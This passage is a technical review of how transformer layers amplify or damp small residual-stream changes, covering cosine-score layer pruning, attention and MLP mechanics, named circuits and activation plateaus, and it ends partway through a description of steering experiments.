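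Gromov and colleagues' argument assumes, without stating it, that later layers amplify a small change only modestly. The theorem confirms that the argument needs this assumption, since nothing in the architecture guarantees it. But pruning by cosine score can work without a guarantee, as long as low-scoring layers are dispensable in most trained models.

### Removing single layers from trained models

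Hinostroza and colleagues tested three open 32-layer models, Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, on ten datasets. Six are multiple-choice tests: BoolQ, HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). The other four are C4 (web text), CodeAlpaca (programming instructions), LIMA (general instructions) and MathInstruct (mathematics problems). On these four, the model had to predict the last token of each example.

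They removed each layer in turn, without any fine-tuning, and measured accuracy. To compare tests on which guessing gives different results, they defined the relevance of a layer as

$$1 - \frac{\max(\text{accuracy without the layer} - r,\ 0)}{\text{accuracy with the layer} - r}$$

where $r$ is the accuracy of guessing. The relevance is zero if removing the layer changes nothing, and one if accuracy falls to the level of guessing or below it. It is negative if the model does better without the layer.

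Their main example is layer 16 of OLMo, in the middle of the stack. It has a very low cosine score, but removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66 per cent over the ten datasets and left the model doing no better than guessing on ARC-Challenge.

The 66 per cent is most likely the average of the adjusted relevance, though Hinostroza and colleagues do not state whether it is adjusted for guessing. It can hardly be a fall in percentage points. *OLMo* (2024), which introduced the model, reports its accuracy on the same six multiple-choice tests, from 48.5 on ARC-Challenge to 78.4 on PIQA. If the model fell to guessing on all six, it would lose about 31 points on average. Even if its accuracy on the other four datasets fell from 100 to zero, the average loss over all ten would be less than 59 points. The figure could also be the unadjusted loss as a share of the original accuracy, but that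 could not exceed about 67 per cent even if the model lost all its ability on every dataset. On PIQA, where guessing scores 50, an adjusted loss of 66 per cent would take accuracy from 78.4 to about 60.

This is a large effect for one layer out of 32, and it is unlikely to be due to sampling. In a separate check on Llama-3-8B, Hinostroza and colleagues found that about 500 examples were enough to separate the relevant layers from the irrelevant ones. OLMo also depends heavily on layer 8. In Pythia, layers 17 to 31 all have cosine scores near zero, yet removing some of them significantly damages the model.

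Other models have critical layers in the middle too. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that zeroing out a single layer, either 15 or 18 in Llama or 23 in Qwen, substantially reduced accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems. The same layers were critical in every version of each model, regardless of further training. These layers would be further examples of the mismatch seen in OLMo only if they also had low cosine scores.

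### How well the score predicts the damage

Hinostroza and colleagues also compared the cosine score with the change in accuracy across layers and datasets. They excluded the first two and last two layers of each model as obvious outliers, leaving 28 layers and 280 comparisons per model. The correlation was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, so removing layers with higher scores tended to reduce accuracy more, as expected if size matters. But the relationship is weak. A straight-line fit would account for about 21 per cent of the variation in Pythia, 5 per cent in Mistral and 2 per cent in OLMo.

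The comparison probably makes the score look somewhat worse than it is, because it leaves out the outermost layers. Those layers tend to have high scores and to be important, so including them would probably strengthen the correlation. Leaving them out makes sense for deciding which layers to prune, since people already know to keep them, but less sense for testing whether size is related to importance.

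Pooling the datasets also weakens the correlation. A layer's cosine score hardly changes between datasets, but the damage from removing the layer varies much more. Without layer 14, OLMo lost about 41 per cent of its accuracy on MathInstruct and about 1 per cent on CodeAlpaca. Without layer 23, Mistral did about 25 per cent better on MathInstruct but about 6 per cent worse on CodeAlpaca. No measure that gives a layer the same value on both datasets can predict both results. The score might do better at predicting the average damage over many tasks, which is what matters for pruning a general-purpose model, but it would still be misleading about what a layer does for any particular task.

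A smaller problem is that Hinostroza and colleagues computed the cosine score and the accuracy on differently formatted inputs. For the four text collections, they joined examples into long sequences to compute the score, but measured accuracy on one example at a time. For the multiple-choice tests, they listed the answer options in the prompt only when computing the score. Since the score varies so little between datasets, the format probably makes little difference.

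At least one other measure, like the cosine score, correlates only weakly with the damage from removing a layer. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) uses the factor by which a layer itself enlarges or shrinks a change relative to the stream. In Llama-2-7B, the distance of this factor from one correlated at 0.46 with the rise in perplexity after removing the layer. That is about as strong as the correlation for the cosine score in Pythia, although the models and the measures of damage differ.

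### The ranking results

Hinostroza and colleagues also ranked the 28 layers from least to most relevant, once by cosine score and once by actual damage. They did this for each model and dataset, and a layer's two ranks differed in 93.8 per cent of the 840 cases.

This figure is much weaker evidence than it seems. A random ranking of 28 layers would give a layer the wrong rank 27 times in 28, or about 96.4 per cent of the time, so the cosine score was only slightly better than chance at finding the exact rank. But a good measure could also fail this test. If a measure swapped the least relevant layer with the second least relevant, the third with the fourth, and so on, it would get every rank wrong, yet its ranking would have a correlation of 0.99 with the true one.

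The exact ranking of layers is also partly noise, because many layers do similarly little damage when removed. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* reports that, for 21 of the 31 layers tested in Llama-2-7B, removing the layer on its own raises perplexity by less than 0.5. The order of these layers may depend on which examples are in the test.

Hinostroza and colleagues partly allow for this by separately counting substantial errors, which made up 53.6 per cent of cases. But they do not say how many places off a rank must be to count as substantial, so we cannot tell from this figure how bad the cosine score is. If the threshold were eight places, a random ranking would also make substantial errors in 53.6 per cent of cases. If it were five places, a random ranking would make them in about 70 per cent of cases, and the score would be clearly better than chance.

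The correlations are better evidence, because they reflect how much damage each removal did. Together with examples like OLMo's layer 16, they make a good case that the size of a layer's change poorly predicts the damage from removing it, at least among the middle layers. Hinostroza and colleagues also got more accurate pruned models when they chose which layers to remove by measured damage instead of cosine score.

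### Whether layer 16 is a snowball

Poor prediction does not necessarily mean that later layers amplified the change. Hinostroza and colleagues say they observed a snowball effect at OLMo's layer 16, but they measured a low cosine score and a large total effect. Amplification by later layers would explain this combination, but so would other things.

Another possible explanation is that the layer changes a few tokens' vectors a lot but still scores low because the score is an average over tokens. If a layer rotated one token's vector by 90 degrees in a text of 4,096 tokens and left the others alone, its score would be about 0.00024. If later layers relied heavily on that token, removing the layer could wreck the output even if no later layer amplified anything. The layer's contribution could also affect the logits directly.

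One could test whether later layers amplify a small change made by layer 16 by running OLMo with and without that layer and comparing the two residual streams after each later layer. If they do, the difference between the streams would start as a small fraction of the stream's norm and grow to a large one. No published study appears to have done this for layer 16.

Csordás and colleagues came closest, using a different model, Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped each layer in turn on ten school mathematics problems and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed relative to its normal length. They kept the largest change over all tokens and problems to avoid missing layers that matter only occasionally. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly affected later contributions. Skipping one in the second half affected them much less, but changed the model's output about as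 much.

These results don't fully fit either view. Except for the last few, layers in the second half of this model make much smaller contributions relative to the stream than layers in the first half. If size were a good guide to importance, skipping these layers should have changed the output less. But if their small contributions mattered because later layers amplified them, skipping them should have changed later contributions a lot. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these layers make important but mostly independent adjustments to the prediction. But their measure, like Kim and Lim's ratio, does not give the gain.

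Whether a change snowballs may also depend on its initial size. Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, added random vectors to the stream of Llama-2-7B. When the vectors were 0.01 per cent as long as the stream, they grew relative to it in every layer tested. Vectors 1 per cent as long typically shrank relative to it if they were added in the middle or late layers. The second layer's contribution in the worked proof is also 1 per cent as long as the stream, but unlike a random vector, it points in exactly the direction that the third layer amplifies.

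## How the parts of a later layer can enlarge a small change

In the transformer that Hinostroza and colleagues constructed, one very large weight did all the amplifying. Trained models could amplify a small change without such a weight. Every later layer contains normalisation, attention and an MLP, and each of these enlarges some small changes and shrinks or erases others, depending on the direction of the change and the state of the residual stream when it arrives.

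### The MLP

An MLP consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes the dot product $w \cdot x$ of its weight vector $w$ and the normalised stream $x$, then applies a nonlinear function. It scales a fixed output vector by the result and adds it to the stream.

If a neuron has the function $\max(0,\ w \cdot x - 1)$, where $w$ has length 1, and an output vector of length 50, then a change to $x$ of length 0.2 in the direction of $w$ raises $w \cdot x$ by 0.2. If $w \cdot x$ rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the neuron's value rises from 0 to 0.1, and its contribution grows from zero to a vector of length 5, which is 25 times as long as the change to $x$. If $w \cdot x$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the neuron's value stays at zero and its contribution does not change.

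A Jacobian would be badly wrong in the first case. At 0.9 the neuron's slope is zero, so the Jacobian predicts no response to the step up to 1.1. At 1.1 the slope is 50, so it predicts a change of 10 for the step back down to 0.9, twice the actual change. The flat stretch with a sudden rise at its edge is a one-neuron version of an activation plateau, a range of stream values within which the output hardly changes.

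A hundred neurons with the same $w$ and the same threshold, each with an output vector of length 0.5 in a shared direction, would together produce the same response, so no single neuron has to be this extreme. Many models use a smoother activation function, which makes the response start more gradually.

How strongly a trained MLP responds depends on much more than the length of its input. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023) describes feeding the MLPs of GPT-2 XL random vectors scaled to the size that normalisation would give them. The random vectors activated about four times as many neurons as real residual stream vectors did, and produced much longer outputs. Experiments that push the stream in random directions may therefore activate neurons that ordinary text does not.

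### Attention

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. For the current token, each head computes a query vector from the stream. It compares this query with a key vector from each available token to give that token a score. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head then multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so each gets a weight of 0.50. If a change raises one score by 2, that token's weight becomes

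$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + 1} \approx 0.88$$

and the head's output moves by 0.38 times the difference between the two value vectors. If these vectors have length 10 and stand at right angles, the output changes by about 5.4.

The change in the query can be much smaller than that. A head with 64 dimensions divides the product of query and key by 8 to get the score. If two keys differ by a vector of length 16, a change of length 1 in the query, along that vector, shifts one score by 2 relative to the other. The vector that then enters the stream comes from another token, and its length does not depend on the length of the change in the query.

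Attention amplifies a change most when the tokens' scores are nearly tied. If one token's score already leads by 6, raising it by another 2 moves the token's weight only from 0.9975 to 0.9997, and the output in the example changes by 0.03.

A change to one token's stream can also spread to other tokens, because it alters the key and value that every later token can use. Suppose a change of length 1 at one token causes changes of length 0.5 at each of a hundred later tokens. The combined change across all 101 tokens has length $\sqrt{1 + 100 \times 0.25} \approx 5.1$, although no single token's stream has changed by more than 1. Someone who measured gain at only one later token would find damping, because the change there is half as long as the original.

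### Normalisation

Write $\hat{x} = x / \lVert x \rVert$ for the direction of the stream. A small change $\delta$ makes the stream longer by $\hat{x} \cdot \delta$, the part of the change that points along the stream. Dividing the altered stream by its new length gives

$$\frac{x + \delta}{\lVert x + \delta \rVert} \approx \frac{x + \delta}{\lVert x \rVert}\left(1 - \frac{\hat{x} \cdot \delta}{\lVert x \rVert}\right) \approx \hat{x} + \frac{\delta - \hat{x}(\hat{x} \cdot \delta)}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

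so the Jacobian is

$$\frac{I - \hat{x}\hat{x}^{\top}}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

The numerator removes the part of the change that points along the stream, and the denominator divides the rest by the stream's length. RMSNorm also multiplies the result by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, and by its learned constants. LayerNorm, an older form, first subtracts the average of the entries, so it also removes any change that is the same in every coordinate.

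If we ignore the learned constants, RMSNorm therefore multiplies a sideways change by $\sqrt{d} / \lVert x \rVert$. With 4,096 coordinates, this factor is 4 if the stream has length 16 and 0.1 if it has length 640. Normalisation enlarges sideways changes when the stream is short and shrinks them when it is long, but their size relative to the stream stays the same.

This lowers the gain of the MLP neuron above. In a stream of length 640, a change must have length 2 to reach the neuron as a change of 0.2. The neuron's contribution then changes by 5. The stream still carries the original change of length 2, so if the two vectors are at right angles, the difference after the layer has length 5.4, and the absolute gain is 2.7 instead of 25.

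A change in the stream's length also survives, because normalisation acts only on the copy of the stream that goes into attention or the MLP. Suppose a change stretches the stream from length 100 to 110. The next layer gets the same normalised input as before, so it adds the same vector. If that vector has length 50 and is at right angles to the stream, it turns the original stream by 26.6 degrees but the stretched one by only 24.4. The two streams now differ in direction by about 2 degrees, and all later layers can respond to this difference.

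Sun and colleagues argued that deep layers stop responding to changes because the divisor keeps growing. Growing weights could offset this, and in GPT-2 XL they seem to. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that the matrices that attention heads use to write to the stream grow with depth at about the same rate as attention's actual output. When the MLPs in layers 30 to 43 received random inputs of a fixed size, their outputs also grew with depth at the observed rate. So a late layer in this model may respond to a change of a given length about as strongly as an earlier one. The mechanism is unclear, though, because no single MLP weight matrix grows at that rate.

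### Compounding, and the stream's own growth

A change that grows by 10 per cent per layer becomes $1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$ times as long over 20 layers. It is amplified relative to the stream only if the stream grows more slowly. The table shows this comparison for four models, using the stream growth rates given earlier for GPT-2 XL and those in *Intrinsic Structure*.

| Model | Growth of the stream per layer | Relative gain per layer if a change grows by 10 per cent |
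|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 1.05 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.7% | 1.02 |
| GPT-2 small | 11.1% | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.6% | 0.83 |

In GPT-2 XL the stream grows steadily from layer 5 to layer 41. Over 20 of those layers it becomes 2.4 times as long, so a change that grew 10 per cent per layer, or 6.7-fold in total, would have a relative gain of 2.8. In Qwen3-8B-Base the stream grows much faster, so a change growing at the same 10 per cent would shrink sharply relative to it. These rates of stream growth may not hold for a whole model, since *Intrinsic Structure* covers only a range of layers in each. Over the range in Qwen3-8B-Base, the stream grew 4.4-fold, which takes only about five layers at that model's rate.

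According to *LayerRoPE*, the stream often grows by several orders of magnitude between the first layer and the last. If it grows a thousandfold over 80 layers, a change has to grow by about 9 per cent per layer to keep its share of the stream. In some models from EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, the stream instead gets shorter over parts of the stack, so a change that stays the same length there becomes larger relative to the stream.

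Multiplying gains in this way also assumes that each layer enlarges the change in the direction it has after the previous layer. Researchers can check how often that happens by measuring the Jacobians of whole models.

### An "amplification effect" in training

The phrase "amplification effect" already has another meaning in research on transformers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, used it to explain why deep post-norm models often fail to train. They asked how far the output moves if one slightly changes the weights of all $N$ layers at the start of training, when the weights are still random. Their estimate of the variance of this movement is

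$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i^2 \, C$$

where $\beta_i^2$ is the share of the variance after layer $i$ that comes from that layer's own contribution, and $C$ is a constant. If all contributions are equally large, $\beta_i^2$ is $1/i$ in a pre-norm model, and the sum grows with the logarithm of $N$. In a post-norm model $\beta_i^2$ stays constant, and the sum grows in proportion to $N$. Going from 24 to 96 layers would therefore raise it by about 36 per cent with pre-norm and fourfold with post-norm. The estimate fitted measured output changes almost perfectly when the weight changes were random ($R^2 = 0.99$), and less well when they were real training updates ($R^2 = 0.75$).

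The sum by Liu and colleagues describes a different effect from amplification in a forward pass, where the weights stay fixed and one layer's contribution changes. In their sum, the output moves further in a deeper model because more layers have changed and each adds its own term, and the changes don't multiply from layer to layer. Their result is also about untrained networks, so it gives little indication of how a trained model responds to a change in the residual stream.

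### Changes of direction and changes of length

The Jacobian of normalisation suggests that later layers should respond more to a change in the stream's direction than to an equally large change in its length. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) compared the two in Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model that uses LayerNorm, on 281 sentences from Wikipedia. They either turned the stream in a random direction without changing its length, or stretched or shrank it without turning it, and they moved it the same distance in both cases. For a stream of length 20, moving it a distance of 5 means turning it by about 14 degrees or changing its length by a quarter.

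They made these changes at all tokens and at each of the layers from 8 to 15. With a distance of 5, the altered stream differed from the original as follows:

| | Turned | Stretched or shrunk |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, after the first change | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Layer 15, after the last change | 35.9 | 12.7 |
| Layer 20 | 78.4 | 26.2 |
| Layer 23, the final layer | 123.8 | 38.9 |
| Growth from layer 8 to the end | 24.8 times | 7.8 times |
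| Growth from layer 15 to the end | 3.4 times | 3.1 times |

Vardhan and Teja report the growth from layer 8 to the end as amplification, but their figures include the effect of seven more pushes after the first. Eight pushes of length 5 in independent directions would typically add up to about $5\sqrt{8} \approx 14$ without any amplification. At layer 15, the stretched or shrunk streams were no more than about 14 from the original. The turned streams were much further away, which suggests real amplification, unless the pushes at different layers pointed in similar directions.

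After the last push, both differences grew at nearly the same rate, about 17 and 15 per cent per layer. This makes sense if changes in length turn into changes in direction as later layers add their contributions. So the experiment gives little reason to think a single change in direction would grow three times as much as a single change in length.

The difference between the turned stream and the original grew from 35.9 at layer 15 to 123.8 at the final layer, but it may not have grown at all as a share of the stream. The original stream was only about 15 to 25 long at the layers where Vardhan and Teja changed it, so the change was no longer small by layer 15. Two vectors can differ by 123.8 only if at least one of them is about 62 or longer, so at least one of the two streams must also have grown a lot by the final layer.

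Turning the stream by a distance of 5 raised the prediction loss by 3.76, from 4.11 in the unaltered model, while changing its length raised the loss by only 0.70. But accuracy on a test of subject-verb agreement fell by 20.4 percentage points when the length changed and by only 1.6 when the direction changed.

To find out how the damage arose, Vardhan and Teja repeated the altered runs but put back the attention outputs from the unaltered run. This undid 28.4 per cent of the increase in loss from turning the stream and 15.2 per cent of the increase from changing its length. Putting back the LayerNorm outputs undid 13.7 per cent of the increase from turning the stream and 29.9 per cent of the increase from changing its length. They think that most of the remaining damage goes through the MLPs and the stream itself.

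Vardhan and Teja warn that their results may not carry over to directions that a model uses to represent something, and that changes of equal distance need not affect a model equally. The pattern varied between models. In OPT-1.3B, changes of direction again did more damage to the loss than changes of length, but restoring attention helped more after a change of length. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, small changes of length did about five times as much damage as small changes of direction. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalisation is responsible, but that can't be the whole explanation, because RMSNorm also removes a change of length from the input to the next part of the layer. Differences in stream length between the models may have played a role, since the same distance is a bigger change in a shorter stream.

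### A circuit that works by moving attention

The best evidence that trained models use attention in the way described above comes from tracing individual computations. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, chooses between two names. One of their examples begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after John has given a drink to someone. The model prefers the right name, here Mary, in 99.3 per cent of such sentences. They traced this to 26 attention heads, which work roughly as follows:

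1. At the second "John", several heads register that the name has occurred before and where.
2. At the last word, four heads in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second "John" and copy this information into the last word's stream.
3. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, the "name movers", compute their queries from that stream. The copied information lowers their attention to "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the logit of that name.

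The four heads in the second step thus affect the answer by changing where later heads attend. To check this, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' output with their output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only in the input to the name movers' queries. The name movers then attended more to "John" and less to "Mary", and the model's preference for "Mary" fell significantly. This is an indirect effect, as defined earlier, because the four heads change the answer through what the name movers add.

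Wang and colleagues did not measure how small the copied information is relative to the stream. Later work gets closer to this. A head's score for a pair of tokens, before scaling, can be written as

$$\sum_k (x_d \cdot u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot x_s)$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the normalised streams of the current token and the token it may attend to. The directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ and the strengths $\sigma_k$ come from the head's weights. A change of length $\varepsilon$ along $u_k$ shifts the score by $\varepsilon \sigma_k (v_k \cdot x_s)$, which can be large if $\sigma_k$ is large and the other token's stream points strongly along $v_k$. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) found that the scores in GPT-2 small usually depend on 20 or fewer of a head's 64 pairs of directions, and often on just two or three. An earlier head can therefore redirect a later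 one by writing along very few directions.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced what earlier components write along these directions, using a method that builds on Franco and Crovella's *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025). For each head that attends strongly to a token, they removed such contributions from the stream until the head's attention to that token fell below a threshold. Most of the signals they found in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B used a single direction.

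Removing signals often changed how well the models completed sentences like the one about Mary and John, and it had a larger effect than removing random signals. Yet the stream's length hardly changed, and its cosine similarity to the original stayed close to 0.99. This similarity gives a cosine score of about 0.01, well within the range that pruning methods treat as a sign of redundancy. At that score, the removed piece can still be about 14 per cent as long as the stream, so the changes are small but not tiny. Franco and colleagues measured the effect on the answer, not the gain from layer to layer.

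Similar circuits exist in larger models. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) gave models short texts in which boxes contain objects and two boxes swap contents, then asked what one box contains. In a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads.

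One group of these heads determines where the answer-retrieving heads attend. Oh and Demberg replaced only this group's attention weights with those from a text in which the answer was in a different position. The logit of the object at that position in the original text rose by 6.79. When the other text had different objects but the answer was in the same position, the logit of the new object rose by only 0.26. So the attention weights carried information about the answer's position but almost none about which object it was.

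These circuits show that a later head can turn a small signal into a different answer, but the rest of the model sometimes offsets the change. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the model's preference for "Mary" fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over their role.

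## The view that later layers damp and correct small changes

Other researchers expect later layers to damp small changes rather than amplify them. They argue that a trained model has to do this because its own layers keep producing small errors that would otherwise accumulate. Their argument starts from the idea that a model can represent more features than its residual stream has dimensions.

### Why a crowded stream needs correction

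A feature is something that a model represents, such as the language of a text or its sentiment. Many researchers assume that each feature has its own direction in the stream. In 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. If only a few features are active at a time, a model can therefore use many more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

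The drawback is interference, because reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 1/64, or 0.016. With 100 active features of strength one, the reading for an absent feature is typically off by about $\sqrt{100}/64 \approx 0.16$.

That error does little harm if the model only has to tell 0 from 1 at the end. It is more serious if later layers compute with it. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case. Its basic operation is the logical AND of two features, which a neuron can compute as $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. If $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0.16 when it should be 0, the neuron returns 0.16 instead of 0, so the new feature has the same error. Over many layers, errors can grow exponentially.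 If each layer doubled them, an error of 0.01 would exceed 1 after seven layers.

Hänni and colleagues prove that if a vector holds many features with small enough interference between them, one MLP layer can return the same features with the interference divided by a large factor. This works for up to about $d^{1.5}$ features in $d$ dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors. They alternate these layers with computing layers to build networks that can carry out very long logical calculations in superposition, so half of the layers only damp small errors.

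If trained models work similarly, they should also damp small changes unrelated to interference, including the loss of a small contribution. A contribution would then matter only if it was large enough for later layers to treat it as a feature rather than noise.

This is a good reason to look for damping, but the proof is about hand-built networks with no attention, no residual stream, and features that are either on or off. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also says that a layer computing new features from compressed ones has to control the interference in its output. But *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that trained networks need not use the same mechanisms as hand-built ones, and that having far fewer dimensions than features does not by itself show that a layer computes in superposition.

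### Plateaus around real states

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested the prediction in GPT-2 small in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They took the residual stream vector at the last token of ten-token web texts, just after the first layer, and rotated it in random directions without changing the vector's length. The output probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, so the real vectors lay on activation plateaus. There was no plateau when they started from a random vector instead of a real one.

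A forty-degree turn is large, since the altered vector differs from the original by 68 per cent of its length. A layer that made this turn would have a cosine score of 0.23. Yet Franco and colleagues changed the same model's answers by removing signals with a cosine score of only about 0.01. They had picked those signals because later attention heads read them, so the width of a plateau in random directions is weak evidence of how far the stream can move in a chosen direction without changing the output.

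Heimersheim and Mendel warn that their results may have a trivial explanation, which is that the model behaves strangely when given a random vector unlike anything it processes in normal use. A commenter on their post argued that the results would follow even without superposition, as long as the model behaves correctly and represents features as directions. Heimersheim replied that the results still seem to require some kind of error correction, though not necessarily the kind in the theory.

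In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually changed one real state into another. They ran models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families on two texts and recorded the residual stream at the last token after the first layer. Then they replaced that state with mixtures of the two recorded vectors, going from one to the other in 50 steps, and measured how far the final state moved.

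In one pair of texts, both began "The house at the end of the street was", and the next word was either "very" or "in". For this pair, the final state hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. A second pair differed only in whether a dusty book gave off a cloud of "mist" or "dust", and the final state moved at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that the first two texts lie in different stable regions, while the second two lie in the same one.

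Models with random weights gave nearly straight curves for unrelated texts. The jumps got sharper with training and were sharper in larger models, so plateaus are learned. The plateaus also seem to be large, since a path that crossed one boundary typically switched hundreds or thousands of neurons' gates between positive and negative. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but Gemma was a notable exception.

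The curves in these experiments show the distance moved as a share of the total distance between the two final states. This share has to go from 0 to 1 along the path, so if it stays flat over 80 per cent of the path, it has to rise at five times the average rate over the remaining 20 per cent. A plateau between two different outputs therefore always comes with a boundary where the later layers respond much more strongly than average. The curves do not show whether the absolute gain is below one on the plateau, because dividing by the total distance removes that information.

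### Where plateaus come from

Later experiments on GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, traced plateaus to particular parts of the model. They also start with two texts that differ only in their last token. The experimenter moves the stream at that token from one text's direction to the other's, adjusting its length evenly along the way, and lets the rest of the model run. At any later layer, the relative distance

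$$d = \frac{\lVert x - x_A \rVert}{\lVert x - x_A \rVert + \lVert x - x_B \rVert}$$

shows where the resulting state $x$ lies between the states $x_A$ and $x_B$ that the two texts produce there. It is 0 at the first text's state and 1 at the second's.

Each layer that the altered stream passed through made the plateaus flatter and the boundary between them sharper. Starting the change earlier had the same effect as measuring it later, so the number of layers between the change and the measurement mattered most. With that number held constant, plateaus also appeared late in the model, so no single layer creates them, although late layers sharpened them less than early layers did.

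To separate the effect of attention from that of the MLPs, the experimenter can freeze one of them by setting its output at every step to its average over all steps. Freezing attention changed the curves only a little, while freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely. Attention could also have produced plateaus in principle, because a softmax hardly responds once one token's score is far ahead. However, the test limits attention's role because it changes only the last token, which leaves no later tokens for the change to spread to.

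The plateaus also don't depend on normalisation. A version of GPT-2 Large with LayerNorm replaced by a linear operation gave almost identical curves. That version was trained further from the ordinary model after the replacement, so LayerNorm may still contribute in the original. The stream gets shorter near the boundary, and dividing by a shorter length, as LayerNorm does, enlarges a change.

The Jacobians of the MLPs are consistent with this. Their overall size peaked at the point on the path where the later state moved fastest, and the peak was narrower in deeper layers. More neurons per unit of distance also switched between positive and negative output there. The pattern resembles the single neuron described earlier, whose response is flat below a threshold and steep above it, but here many neurons over many layers produce the flat stretch and the jump.

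These detailed results come from one older model and mainly from one pair of texts with clear plateaus. Other pairs gave nearly straight curves. However, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) also observed in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that MLPs do most of the correcting in newer models.

### A toy stack of layers

A simple formula shows how repeated layers can produce both damping and amplification. Let $t$ be the position of the stream on the path between two texts, with 0 for the first text and 1 for the second, and suppose every layer moves it to

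$$f(t) = 3t^2 - 2t^3$$

The points 0, 0.5 and 1 stay where they are. Every point below 0.5 moves towards 0, and every point above 0.5 moves towards 1.

| Starting position | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 layer | 0.028 | 0.352 | 0.485 | 0.515 | 0.972 |
| After 2 layers | 0.002 | 0.284 | 0.478 | 0.522 | 0.998 |
| After 5 layers | 0.000 | 0.028 | 0.425 | 0.575 | 1.000 |
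| After 10 layers | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.075 | 0.925 | 1.000 |

One layer multiplies a very small change by the slope, $f'(t) = 6t(1-t)$. The slope is 1.5 at the middle, so ten layers multiply a very small change there by $1.5^{10} \approx 58$. The table shows a slightly larger change, from 0.49 to 0.51, which grows from 0.02 to 0.85. This is a smaller factor, about 42, because the last layers have little room left to push the two points apart. The slope is zero at 0 and 1, so a change from 0 to 0.1 shrinks to 0.028 after one layer and to 0.002 after two.

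The boundary also narrows with depth, as it does in GPT-2 Large. The rise from 0.1 to 0.9 takes up about 61 per cent of the path after one layer and about 2 per cent after ten.

Suppose an earlier layer contributes 0.02 to $t$. If it moves the stream from 0.08 to 0.10, removing the layer makes practically no difference after a few more layers, but if it moves the stream from 0.49 to 0.51, removing it changes the output almost completely. So the view that later layers damp small changes and the view that they amplify them could both be right about the same model, for different inputs. The remaining disagreement would be about how often real texts leave the stream near a boundary.

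A layer's own contribution is also distinct from its gain in this formula. A layer in this stack adds $f(t) - t$, which is zero at $t = 0.5$, where its gain is highest. So measuring the size of the later layers' contributions would not reveal that those layers would enlarge a change.

In a real transformer, the residual stream has thousands of dimensions and the layers differ from one another. The stream's state can be far from the edge of a plateau in most directions and close to it in a few. The toy map also has only two outcomes, while a language model has to preserve many distinctions at once, some of them gradual.

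### Newer models and rival explanations

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that the plateaus seen in GPT-2 also occur in six newer models from different families, including Gemma-2-9B. They also report that a change along a mixture of two feature directions has to be larger than a change along either direction alone to leave the plateau.

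Finlayson and colleagues studied models from the Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families with seven or eight billion parameters. They drew a circle through a real state, centred on the origin so that every vector on it had the same length, and sent points on the circle through several layers. The layers stretched the space where neighbouring points moved apart quickly. Real states lay in regions of little stretching, which the researchers call basins.

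When the circle passed through two real states, a barrier of strong stretching separated them. Pairs of artificial states, made by shuffling coordinates among real ones or by sampling vectors with the same average and covariance, usually shared one basin with no barrier between them. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial pairs very well in all the models. So real states look like points on separate plateaus with boundaries between them, and matching their overall statistics is not enough to reproduce this structure.

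Later layers also seem to move artificial states towards the regions where real ones lie. At many layers, artificial states got shorter, which means the layer's contribution pointed against them, while real states mostly got longer. After more layers, the artificial states began to grow at nearly the same rate as real ones. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a sign of error correction spread over many layers.

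They then tested whether boundaries matter for the output by steering, which means adding a vector to the stream to change what the model does. Turning the stream at only the first token of a Llama model's answer, far enough to cross a boundary, made the model refuse to answer a harmless question. They also steered Llama from English to Chinese. In one method they added a vector of the same length every time, tuned on other examples. In another they chose the length for each token so that the stream landed at the point of least stretching beyond the boundary:

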